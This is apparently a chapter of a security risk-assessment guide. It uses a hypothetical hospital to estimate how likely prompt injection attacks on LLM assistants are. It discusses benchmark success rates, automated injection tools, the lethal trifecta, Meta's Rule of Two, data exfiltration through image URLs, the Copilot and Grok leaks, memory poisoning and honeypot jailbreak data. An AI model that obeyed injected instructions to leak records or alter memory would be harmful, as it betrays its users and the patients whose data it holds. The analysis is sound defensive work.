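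An attacker may need to understand medicine or hospital routine as well as computers. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, modelled a typical healthcare system built around a language model and rated attacks on it by technical complexity and knowledge of business rules, their term for procedures such as ordering a test, analysing the result and then prescribing.

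They judged that prompt injection needs little of either and gave it a likelihood of 4 out of 5. They gave a 2 to 3 to interfering with the orchestrator, the component that plans tasks and passes them between the model and other software. An attacker would have to know how the clinical steps fit together, so a developer with access to the settings is a more plausible attacker than a stranger. They found that being an insider made no difference for an attacker who intercepts traffic between the user and the website.

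Ordinary security scales tend to miss this kind of knowledge. A ward clerk with no hacking skill may know exactly which phrases in a referral move a patient up the waiting list. In an attack meant to jump the queue, that knowledge could matter more than the skills of a professional hacker abroad who lacks it.

The rating for prompt injection is less convincing. Nagaraja and Bahsi call the attack "always feasible" because it requires only access to the system, not clinical knowledge. Anyone can type an instruction to the booking assistant, but whether the attack succeeds depends on the model and its safeguards, which their two factors don't measure. The scores are also their own judgements, which they plan to check with clinicians and security specialists.

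### Attack success rates

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. It measures resistance only to the attackers in that test. Some of the largest tests are public competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes one in which participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 AI agents. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3%, but most agents broke their rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts.

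AI companies publish their own results in system cards, the reports on safety and capability that accompany new models. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 is unusually detailed. The table shows its results for indirect prompt injection, with the model set to reason before it answers. Red-teamers are people who attack a system to test it.

| Setting | Attacker | Attempts | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
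|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Saved attacks from a competition | 1 | 0.2% | Not tested |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Saved attacks from a competition | Up to 15 | 2.0% | Not tested |
| Coding | Automated tool, trained on earlier models | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 0.56% of attempts | 0.18% |
| Using a computer's screen | Automated tool, trained on the test scenarios | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.54% of attempts | 0.25% |
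| Web browsing | Professional red-teamers | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 3.70% of attempts | 0% |

The security company Gray Swan built its benchmark with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several AI developers. It contains 1,130 attacks, selected because they worked on many models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than Opus 5, with attackers succeeding against it 3.1% of the time on one attempt and 20.0% within 15. The comparison may understate Opus 5's lead, because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have had some.

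According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test reported. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect injections therefore succeeded almost 300 times as often. A hospital that quoted only the direct injection figure would describe the risk to its booking assistant but leave out the risk of attacks reaching its records through email.

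The security company PromptArmor describes its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, as the only known one with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses that others miss. But if it is right, an assessor who relied on any other benchmark would have recorded a success rate of zero for a model that attackers can manipulate.

An attack that never succeeds in testing may still have a success rate above zero. With safeguards on, none of the 1,290 browsing attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. When *n* independent trials produce no success, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, since a higher rate would have produced at least one success at least 95% of the time. For 1,290 attempts, that limit is 0.23%. But ten attempts in the same scenario aren't really independent, and counting the 129 scenarios instead gives a limit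 of 2.3%, so attacks could still succeed in one scenario in fifty.

The safeguards behind that zero have two layers, one that checks incoming material for injected instructions and one that blocks dangerous outgoing actions. Anthropic expects the layers to fail independently because they act at different points. If they do, and each misses 10% of attacks, only 1% would get past both. But acting at different points doesn't guarantee independence. If the attacks that get past the first layer also tend to be harder for the second to detect, as many as 10% could get past both.

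Resistance to injection also gives little protection against insiders. Without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused users' malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison, even though it was good at ignoring hidden instructions. A nurse who asks the records assistant for a neighbour's file does so as a legitimate user, so the hospital would have to test such requests separately.

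### Repeated attempts

A success rate of 1% sounds low, but attackers can try again. If each attempt works with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is:

> 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

If the attacker sends the same text 100 times, and that text either always works on this assistant or never does, the chance of success stays at 1%, because the 1% is the chance of having chosen a working text. The chance may also fall between this and the result for 100 independent attempts, as when an attacker has ten unrelated tricks and words each in ten ways.

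| The 100 attempts | Chance of at least one success | Expected number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unrelated attacks | 63% | 1 |
| 10 tricks, each tried 10 times | 10% | 1 |
| 1 trick, tried 100 times | 1% | 1 |

The expected number of successes is the same in every row. In the last row, it comes from a 1% chance of a hundred successes. To work out its chance of getting through the year unharmed, the hospital also needs to know how varied the attempts are.

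Published tests fall between the extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older Anthropic model on a Gray Swan benchmark. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% within ten, close to the measured rate, and 99% within 100, far above it. Attacks probably succeeded early in some of the test situations and kept failing in others, however often the attacker tried.

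The screen-use test of Opus 5 is an extreme case because all the successful attacks came from one of its 14 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in about 15 of 2,800 attempts overall, or 0.54%, but in about 7.5% of the 200 attempts on that scenario. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, each scenario would have had about a 66% probability of being broken at least once in 200 attempts, and roughly nine of the 14 would have been. The 0.54% average therefore doesn't describe any of the scenarios well. A hospital that wants to use this result needs to know whether its assistant resembles the one that broke.

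When some targets are weaker than others, applying the formula to the average success rate overstates the chance of at least one success. The formula can also understate that chance, because someone who learns from the booking assistant's refusals may do much better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first.

Anthropic points out that repeated attempts also increase the chance of detection. Suppose each email has a 1% chance of working and a 5% chance of being noticed, after which the hospital blocks the attacker for good. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then only about 17%, however many emails they send. This limit holds only if the hospital can recognise the attacker's next email, which it often can't when new addresses are free.

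### Thousands of successful attacks may be one attack

Companies sometimes advertise that they tested an agent against thousands of successful attacks. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment that gives a reason to ask how many of those attacks were different from one another.

Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, that generate prompt injections automatically. Both attacked the same small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model to resist PISmith's attacks and another to resist RL-Hammer's, and tested both copies with three attacks that neither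 had been trained on.

The copy with more practice did worse. In its worst test, attackers hijacked it on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's smaller collection. Eight tasks is a small difference, and the team had chosen tasks on which the original model was weak, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four versions of the experiment.

The researchers explain that once a tool finds a trick that works, it keeps using it on task after task. Both tools have checks to encourage variety, but these compare wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that their tool could pass them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The model then trains on thousands of versions of a few attacks and remains vulnerable to others.

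A test with 7,000 attempts may contain only a few independent ones, so its success rate can be much less certain than if all 7,000 were independent. Counting the different techniques would help, but *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated testing of agents, notes that earlier work has no fixed, shared list of techniques for comparing attackers, benchmarks and defences. Until testers agree on one, a hospital can at least ask its supplier how many techniques the successful attacks used and how the supplier told them apart.

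### How AI tools lower the required skill

Tools like PISmith were built for defenders, but they also do work that used to need an expert. In the attack-potential example, the well-defended assistant scored 21 points. If an attacker can download software that writes and tests injections, the attack might take a proficient person rather than an expert (3 points instead of 6) and a week rather than a month (1 instead of 4), and the equipment becomes standard (0 instead of 4). The total falls to 11, which changes the rating from low feasibility to high even though nothing at the hospital has changed.

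Criminals have automated other attacks too. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports on an AI agent that the security company Symantec discovered in the summer of 2026 and described in October. Symantec had set up a honeypot, a decoy server that records what attackers do, to look like an unprotected AI service. The agent's operators mistook it for a real model and sent it their complete instructions.

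The agent takes over models that their owners have left open to the internet and uses them to plan further break-ins. Its instructions tell the model to look for new targets, exploit common web software, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that generate cryptocurrency. It may take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The operators gave it about 74 tools, including ones for scanning the internet and controlling a network of hijacked computers.

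Building this attack took real skill, but running it probably takes much less, because the hijacked model plans the attack and the tools carry it out. The model's owner also pays for the computing, so each attempt costs the attacker close to nothing, and even attacks that rarely succeed can be profitable in bulk. Symantec's evidence doesn't show how often these attacks succeed, because the honeypot recorded the instructions without running them.

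While Symantec was monitoring it, the honeypot received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most of the requests were searches for models, attempts to use stolen keys or searches for exposed settings files. Many AI services use the same interface, so a single scanner can find all of them. The operators' targets include test systems that companies set up in a hurry. If the hospital leaves one online without a password, attackers can use its model without having to trick it, so the model's resistance to prompt injection is irrelevant.

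Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* that Shadowserver, a nonprofit that scans the internet for security problems, found about 4,200 copies of AI hacking tools on servers that anyone could reach. This gives a rough idea of how far such tools have spread, but it doesn't measure how many criminals use them, because legitimate testers use hacking tools too and a careful criminal would keep theirs hidden.

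The amount of skill an attacker can borrow also depends on the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports tests in which Anthropic's models attempted multi-stage cyber operations with cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The low-cost Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3% of the challenges, Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1% and Opus 5.5 completed 67.6%. Ordinary customers don't get the models in this state, so the figures measure capability that the safeguards block. An attacker who gets around the safeguards, or obtains a similar model without any, needs far less skill of their own.

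For the hospital, this mostly changes the share of attackers who are skilled enough. The patient who wants an earlier operation is no better at hacking than before, but can now get help. An assessor who estimated that share at 5% a few years ago because the attack needed an expert should no longer rely on that reason.

### Why a success rate doesn't carry over

A success rate from a system card is not a reliable estimate of the chance that an attempt on the hospital succeeds, because the rate varies widely with the task, even for a single model. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared two results for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked. When the model operated a computer through its screen, an attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the 78.6% rate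 only to 57.1%.

The ranking of models also changes from one test to another. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers were about three times as successful within 15 attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 as against Opus 5, but in web browsing without safeguards, they succeeded four times as often against Opus 5 as against Sonnet 5. Pogorelec reports a similar split for Haiku 5.5. It roughly matched Anthropic's most advanced models against adaptive attackers, who adjust their attacks to the model's responses, but did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. A hospital therefore needs to know what a model will be doing before it can choose the most resistant one.

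The same setting can make attacks succeed less often in one task and more often in another. Letting Opus 4.8 reason before answering cut the attack success rate in coding from 17.4% to 7.0%, but in web browsing the rate was higher with reasoning (31.5%) than without it (17.8%). It would be hard to predict from these results how reasoning affects attacks on an assistant that reads referral letters.

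Tests also leave out obstacles that real attackers face. Anthropic chose its browsing scenarios so that the model would always see the attack. If the records assistant retrieves only one planted email in five, a success rate of 3.7% in the test becomes 0.74% per email sent. The automated attackers could also practise on the test scenarios and make 200 attempts at each, whereas most outsiders don't know how the hospital's assistant is set up.

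Other differences make the test results too optimistic. The published rates with safeguards apply to Anthropic's own products, and a hospital that builds its assistant on the bare model may not have those safeguards. Its assistant may also be easier to attack than any of the test scenarios.

Measured success rates go out of date as models improve and attackers adapt. Without safeguards, the attack success rate in browsing was 3.7% for Opus 5, down from 31.5% for its predecessor. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the defences' developers had reported rates near zero.

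In a milder example, Zorz reports that the Waterloo team also developed its own method of training agents to resist injection. Standard attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, but attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The two figures come from different tasks and count different things, so their ratio doesn't mean much. Still, the hospital should base its estimate on persistent attackers if it expects any.

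A published rate is a reasonable starting point if the hospital has nothing else, but a small test of its own would be more informative. Testers could email invented referrals to the records assistant, trying, say, 20 attack techniques several times each with the hospital's real safeguards switched on. They should record how many emails worked, how many techniques worked at least once, and whether the assistant retrieved each email. They would also have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

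## Data and tools the system can touch

Suppose a planted email gets the records assistant to follow an outsider's instructions. The damage the outsider can do then depends on the assistant's access scope. The outsider can steal patient records only if the assistant can both open them and send data out of the hospital.

The data and tools a system can access determine whether there is an attack path, a sequence of steps from the attacker's entry point to the harm. They also affect how many people try to attack it, because a system that can reach more is worth more to an attacker, and every outside source it reads gives attackers another way in.

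The gain matters most to criminals who attack in bulk. If a convincing referral letter costs $5 and only one in a thousand works, the criminal needs to make $5,000 from each success to break even. Appointment times would never be worth that much, but passwords to the hospital's payment system might be.

Attackers can only respond to what they think an assistant can reach. Microsoft advertises that its Copilot searches a company's email, but few outsiders know which systems a hospital has connected to its own assistant. Giving the hospital's assistant more data may therefore lead to few additional attempted attacks until outsiders learn about it.

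Extra entry points are easier to overlook. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists calendar descriptions, database records and the output of other tools among the places where hostile text can reach a model. If the hospital connects the records assistant to staff calendars, anyone who can send a doctor a meeting invitation can get text to the assistant. The patient records also contain text from outsiders, because patients fill in questionnaires and clerks paste in letters from other clinics. Disconnecting the assistant from the mailbox would remove the easiest entry point but leave these others open.

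### When data has no way out

OWASP's example of the agent that can't send data out is easiest to follow as an attack path. For the records assistant, theft by email takes four steps:

1. An outsider emails hidden instructions to the hospital.
2. The assistant retrieves the email while answering a doctor's question.
3. The assistant follows the instructions and looks up a patient.
4. The assistant sends the patient's details to the outsider.

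The outsider gets nothing without the fourth step, however often the first three happen. OWASP concludes that a company in this position doesn't have to treat the risk.

That conclusion holds only if theft is the company's only concern and the data has no way out. The second condition is harder to meet than it looks. OWASP warns that a manipulated model can put stolen data into the address of an image on the attacker's server. When the chat window loads the image, the request sends the data to that server. A link can send data the same way if the user clicks it. Even an assistant with no tools for taking action can leak data like this if it reads sensitive documents and its chat window displays links or images.

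The hospital therefore has to check whether the assistant has an email tool and also look for web requests, links and images in answers, files shared with other organisations, and calendar invitations to outside addresses.

None of this helps the booking assistant, because an attacker who types to it can read the data directly in its reply. OWASP's example is about indirect injection, where the attacker and the person reading the reply are different people.

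### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave these conditions a name that stuck. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned against combining three things in one agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

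The records assistant has all three.

A single new tool can give an agent all three parts of Willison's trifecta: exposure to untrusted content, access to private data, and a way to send that data out. Willison describes a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It let an agent read public bug reports, which anyone can file, and the user's private code. The agent could also propose code changes in public, where an attacker could read them.

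Willison also lists 17 cases of this kind of data theft in commercial products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which the data left. This suggests that vendors find it easier to block one step of an attack than to make a model ignore hostile instructions. After such a fix, the same model may be just as easy to manipulate in another product.

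An agent that lacks any one part of the trifecta has no path to this particular theft, but having all three doesn't make theft probable. Willison wrote that an attacker can "easily trick" an agent with all three. That was fair in mid-2025, but it overstates the danger for a model like Claude Opus 5, which resisted almost all the saved attacks in the Gray Swan benchmark.

Willison's low opinion of filters has held up better. Vendors advertise products as catching 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security. If each attack has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, someone who sends 20 different attacks has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Removing the system's ability to send data out prevents all 20 from stealing data, including any that use new techniques.

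### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and widens its third part. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

"Change state" covers any action that leaves a system changed, such as editing a record or cancelling a booking. If a task needs all three properties, Meta wants the agent's actions to be approved by a person or checked in some other reliable way.

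The records assistant breaks the rule, and the hospital could comply by dropping any one of the three. Dropping A means reading email only from trusted senders, which defeats the purpose of an assistant that handles referrals. Untrusted text could also still get through, since a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's letter. Meta's example of an internal coding agent uses a stricter filter based on who wrote each piece of text. Dropping B means keeping the assistant away from patient records, which leaves it little to do. The remaining option is to drop C, either by having the assistant write drafts for a doctor to approve or by letting it send email only to addresses inside the hospital.

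Meta also allows an agent's access to change during a session. The agent can start with internet access and no private data, then permanently turn off communication before it opens internal systems. The records assistant could look up a drug online, then lose its web access before it opens a patient's file.

Approval is the weakest of these options because, unlike a block on outside addresses, it depends on someone paying attention. Meta admits that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and a doctor with forty drafts to approve at the end of a shift probably will. The estimate should therefore use a probability below one that a person catches a bad email.

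### Harms that need no way out

An attacker doesn't need to receive any data to delete a patient's allergy entry. The table shows the results of both tests for five harms, assuming in each case that the system has only the access the attack needs.

| Harm | What the attack needs | Trifecta warns? | Rule of Two warns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider obtains a patient's record | Outside text, patient data, a way out | Yes | Yes |
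| An outsider gets an allergy entry deleted | Outside text, permission to edit records | No | Yes |
| An outsider changes the emergency department's address on the hospital's website | Outside text, permission to edit a public page | No | No |
| A patient's referral makes the assistant describe the case as urgent | Outside text, a doctor who believes the answer | No | No |
| A nurse reads a neighbour's file | A login, patient data | No | No |

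The trifecta doesn't cover four of the five because Willison wrote it about data theft. A hospital that declared its assistant safe after removing every way for it to send data out would be using the trifecta beyond its purpose.

The Rule of Two catches the deleted allergy entry, because a records system counts as sensitive and deletion changes its state, but it misses the website, which holds nothing private. *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025), by the trifecta's author, raised this problem soon after Meta published the rule. Meta's diagram had marked the combination of untrustworthy input and the ability to change state as "safe", but that combination can do harm without any private data. If Meta also counted a public page that patients rely on as a sensitive system, the rule would cover the website, but "sensitive" would then mean "anything an attacker could do harm by changing",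 and an assessor would have to identify the harms before applying the rule.

The urgent referral is a more serious gap for a hospital. The assistant only uses tools to read, and the damage happens when a doctor acts on a false summary. Meta counts misinformation in an agent's answer among the "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection, which the rule isn't meant to prevent. A hospital summary that leaves out an allergy could kill the patient, though Meta's classification may be right for an assistant that summarises someone's inbox.

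Neither test helps much with the nurse, who doesn't need prompt injection. Both tests can rule out particular attack paths, but an assessor who starts from the tests instead of a list of harms will miss the paths they don't cover.

### The same model in two hospitals

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang offer a fuller description of what an attacker faces. They define a deployment as six elements:

> S = (M, C, D, T, A, H)

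M is the model, and C is the context, which consists of the prompts and the software that decides what text goes into them. D is the data the system can access, T is its tools, and A is the authority delegated to it. H is human oversight, including the incident response plan.

Suppose two hospitals build a records assistant on the same model.

| Element | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
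| Model | Same | Same |
| Context | Any email that matches the question | Only the referral the doctor has open |
| Data | Every patient's record | Records of the doctor's own patients |
| Tools | Search, email to any address | Search, email to hospital addresses |
| Authority | May open any record and send email on its own | May open the current patient's record and write drafts |
| Human oversight | Someone reads the logs each month | A doctor approves each email |

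The likelihood of theft differs between the two hospitals, even though they use the same model and its system card would give both the same attack success rate. At the first, the assistant can retrieve a planted email when any doctor asks a question, then look up any patient and write to the attacker. At the second, a doctor has to open the planted referral, the assistant can look up only the referred patient, and the email tool rejects the attacker's address. If the second hospital's chat window also blocks outside links and images, the likelihood of theft by this route is close to zero.

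Authority is the element people most often confuse with tools or data. In *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it is authorised to take. A doctor's login may open every record on the ward, but a doctor who asks the assistant about one patient hasn't asked it to search the others. Software that restricts the assistant to that patient's records removes attack paths that the login would leave open.

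Oversight can also vary between users of the same product. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that Manifold Security found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's assistant for the Chrome browser. Other browser extensions could make the assistant read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high by default and critical for users who had switched on a mode in which the assistant acts without asking. These ratings don't measure how likely an attack is, but in the second mode the assistant reads the data silently, so the user loses the chance to notice and stop it.

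Hashemi Natanzi and Tang go further and call tool access and delegated authority "often stronger predictors of risk than model size". This is their judgement and they don't measure it. It fits the two hospitals, but the model still matters. For a public chatbot with no tools and no access to private data, the main danger is what someone can get the model to write, so the model's resistance is most important.

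### The Copilot and Grok leaks

Security researchers disclosed two leaks in August 2026 that show how much the route data takes out of a system matters. One was in Microsoft's Copilot, and news reports confused two products. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) places it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for companies. But Microsoft's advisory lists it as Copilot Web, and Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* (2026) identifies it as the consumer edition. The difference matters to an assessor because the two products read different data.

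The consumer Copilot could read whatever the user had connected to it. According to Sri Lanka CERT, this could include emails, calendar entries, file names and summaries from services such as Google Drive, earlier conversations, and the notes Copilot keeps about the user. If the user opened a malicious link, this data could go to a server the attacker controlled. The attacker gained no permissions beyond the user's, so someone who had connected nothing would have lost much less.

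The security company Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released its fix on 18 August 2026. Microsoft said it had fully mitigated the problem on its own servers, that customers didn't have to do anything, and that it knew of no exploitation. It didn't describe the fix.

The same research found that attackers could also do harm without sending data out, by planting instructions in Copilot's memory that would influence later answers. According to the United Nations University (UNU), the instructions survived password changes and a switch to another device, and users could reliably remove them only by reviewing and resetting the memory by hand. Blocking the attacker's server would have protected the user's emails but left the planted instructions in place.

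Microsoft 365 Copilot had its own flaw that could leak data, which Varonis found and Microsoft fixed in June, again on its servers. Windows Report's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot SearchLeak Vulnerability That Could Expose Emails and Files* lists emails, passwords, access codes, meeting details and company documents among the data at risk. This attack also took a single click. A hospital that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company version, should base its estimate on this case because the August flaw didn't affect that version.

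The other August leak was in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The security company Adversa AI found that text on a web page could make Grok send an attacker's server the user's name, rough location, subscription level and all their prompts in the conversation, according to The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*. Grok had access to less data here than a Copilot with a connected inbox, though people type some very private things to chatbots.

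Adversa reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June. Eleven weeks later, on 20 August, Ars Technica found that Grok was still leaking data, and OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026) also records the flaw as unpatched.

Adversa also tried the attack on Google's Gemini, in what was close to a live test of OWASP's example. The manipulation got Gemini to write material that its safety filters normally block, but the data theft failed because the code that Gemini runs in its chat service can't reach outside websites. An assessor could therefore put the likelihood of data theft by this path at zero for Gemini, but not the likelihood of dangerous content.

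These cases show that attack paths existed in widely used products. In the consumer Copilot, the path remained for eight months after the report. The cases are poor evidence of how often attackers use such paths, because researchers found all three flaws and Microsoft knew of no attacks using the August one.

### Counting sensitive data twice

Patient records seem to raise both the likelihood of an attack, because they attract attackers, and its impact, because losing them is serious. If so, multiplying likelihood by impact would count the records twice and exaggerate the risk to every system that holds sensitive data.

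A form that asks "how sensitive is the data?" under both likelihood and impact can fairly be criticized for counting the same factor twice. The criticism is weaker if the hospital first defines the harmful event, such as an outsider obtaining at least one patient's data through a planted email. Likelihood then depends on whether an attack can reach a record and get it out, and impact depends on how much harm the loss would do.

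The damage from an attack can change without changing its likelihood. If a hospital secretly replaced every record with an invented one and left all the permissions alone, attackers would try as often as before and be just as likely to obtain a record, but the damage would disappear. If they found out about the swap, they would lose interest and make fewer attempts.

Sensitivity affects likelihood through what the data is worth to an attacker, which can be very different from the harm its loss would do to the hospital. A criminal might get $500 for records whose disclosure would cost the hospital millions. Deleting next week's operating schedule would earn most attackers nothing but could force the hospital to cancel a hundred operations.

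The definition of the event also needs to state its size. If the hospital restricts the assistant to one patient per conversation, the chance that an outsider obtains at least one record may hardly change, while the chance of obtaining a thousand falls to almost nothing. The hospital can treat this as a smaller impact for the first event or as a lower likelihood for a separate event, in which an outsider obtains the records of at least a thousand patients. Lowering both the impact and the likelihood of the same event would count the restriction twice.

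Published ratings can bring the double counting back in. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe risk as a function of five factors:

> R = f(E, F, I, D, O)

E is exposure, meaning how many users, documents, tools and outside channels can reach the system. F is how feasible the attack is, I is impact, D is the maturity of the defences (not the data, as in the other formula), and O is how well the organisation can reconstruct what happened. The formula separates reach and feasibility from impact, but the paper's priority levels for typical deployments combine them again. The paper rates a public chatbot without tools "medium" because many people can reach it but it can do little outside the chat, and it rates an email agent "high". An assessor who used that "high" as a likelihood and multiplied it by the impact of a breach would count the impact twice.

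### Removing the email tool

If the hospital stops the records assistant from sending email but still lets it read referrals, the estimate for theft through a planted email changes mainly in one part.

| Part of the estimate | Effect of removing the tool |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Little change at first, because outsiders can't see which tools the assistant has |
| Chance that the assistant follows a planted instruction | About the same, because the model still reads the same emails |
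| Chance that this leads to an outsider obtaining the record | Falls to zero if email was the only way out, and by less if other ways remain |

Other estimates barely change, because a patient can still get a referral described as urgent, a nurse can still read a neighbour's file, and the hospital's prompts still go to the company that runs the model. If the assistant can edit records, an outsider's email can still cause it to change them.

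The last row of the table depends on whether the chat window loads outside images, which the hospital can check in an afternoon. A tester can send an invented referral, ask the assistant to include in its answer an image from a server that the hospital controls, and look at that server's log. If the log shows a request for the image, the assistant still has a way to send data out.

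## Public and internal systems compared

Anyone can message the hospital's booking assistant, but the records assistant requires a login, so the booking assistant seems likely to attract more attacks. Most of the evidence comes from companies that scan the internet for AI servers, or that set up decoys and record who contacts them. These companies report large numbers that are easy to misread.

### Scans of the internet

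*Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports a count by Censys, which maps the internet by contacting addresses and recording what software responds. In July 2026, Censys found nearly 268,000 systems running one of 44 AI-related products, up 63% from about 164,000 nine months earlier. The most common product was n8n, which connects AI agents to other applications. Roughly 77,000 of its nearly 114,000 copies were versions with at least one recently disclosed critical flaw. Censys also found more than 54,000 control panels for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people connect to their personal accounts.

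The total depends on what Censys counts. Censys' *State of the Internet 2026 preview* (2026) reported 294,000 addresses running one of 43 tools, up from about 183,000. The growth is almost the same in both versions of the count (61% and 63%), so it is more trustworthy than either total.

A rising count in a new scan is weaker evidence that more systems are being exposed than a rising count in an established one. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) covers servers that offer tools to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that doesn't enforce a login. Censys had found 12,520 such services four days after it started looking in April, and more than 21,000 about a week later. The increase was probably largely due to its scanners still finding servers that already existed.

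A server that answers a scan may still require a password, and Sabin notes that the findings don't show whether anyone could exploit these systems. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a more worrying result from the company Mysterium VPN, whose researchers found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. Only 2% of them had an HTTP authentication gate, a login check that a web server makes before it answers a request.

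The hospital would be wrong to raise its estimate of attempts by 63%, because someone who scans the whole internet contacts its address whether 164,000 or 268,000 other systems are open. But scanning is more profitable when more addresses lead to something worth taking, so the growth in open systems may persuade more people to scan. Some of the fastest growth is in products with serious known flaws. According to Censys, the number of exposed copies of LiteLLM, a program for running gateways, rose 97% in nine months, and that of Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, rose 169%.

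### Fourteen decoy servers

*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes the traffic that reaches an open AI server. In late October, the fraud-detection company Vectoral put 14 honeypots online. They imitated LiteLLM and two programs for running models on one's own machines, Ollama and vLLM, and appeared to have been left open by mistake. In four weeks, they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, and within a week 700 to 1,000 different addresses were contacting the honeypots each day.

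The table shows the main types of request. A jailbreak is wording meant to make a model ignore its safety rules.

| Type of request | Share of requests | Addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory checks (which models, which version, is it working) | 76.5% | 9,853 |
| Searches for passwords, keys and settings files | 7.5% | 1,362 |
| Attacks on other software, which the decoys weren't running | 6.4% | 1,427 |
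| Using the model without permission | 5.8% | 630 |
| Jailbreaks and attempts to extract the model's instructions | 1.8% | About 33 |
| Tampering with models and settings | 0.7% | 342 |

Each decoy received about 1,100 requests a day, but three-quarters of these were only checks to see what it was running. Some of the checks may have been harmless, because companies like Censys also contact servers for this purpose. Only about 6% of the addresses that contacted the decoys ever sent a request for a model to generate anything.

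The number of requests is also a poor guide to the number of attackers. One client sent 6,408 requests asking for 17 times 19, which made up 1.5% of all requests and about a quarter of those that used a model without permission. The roughly 33 addresses that tried jailbreaks sent more than 200 jailbreak requests each on average. Addresses don't reliably correspond to people either, since one attacker can rent hundreds of them.

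Many visitors tested whether they had found a real model, most often with a riddle about how many sheep remain in a barn. The numbers changed each time so that a canned answer would be wrong. Others asked for the model's exact name and version. These checks make sense for someone who wants to use the model for free or sell access to it. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign in which criminals find open AI services, check that they work and sell the access. Pillar Security's honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions from this campaign between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day.

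A few of Vectoral's visitors tried more ambitious attacks. About 40 requests tried to create a "model" from a protected system file, presumably to read its contents. Three senders tried to scan Vectoral's internal network through a decoy's download function. Others tried to replace the model with their own, which Lenhard considers the most novel attack. An attacker who controls a model's answers can also change the tool calls that the user's software runs.

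### Attacks on gateways

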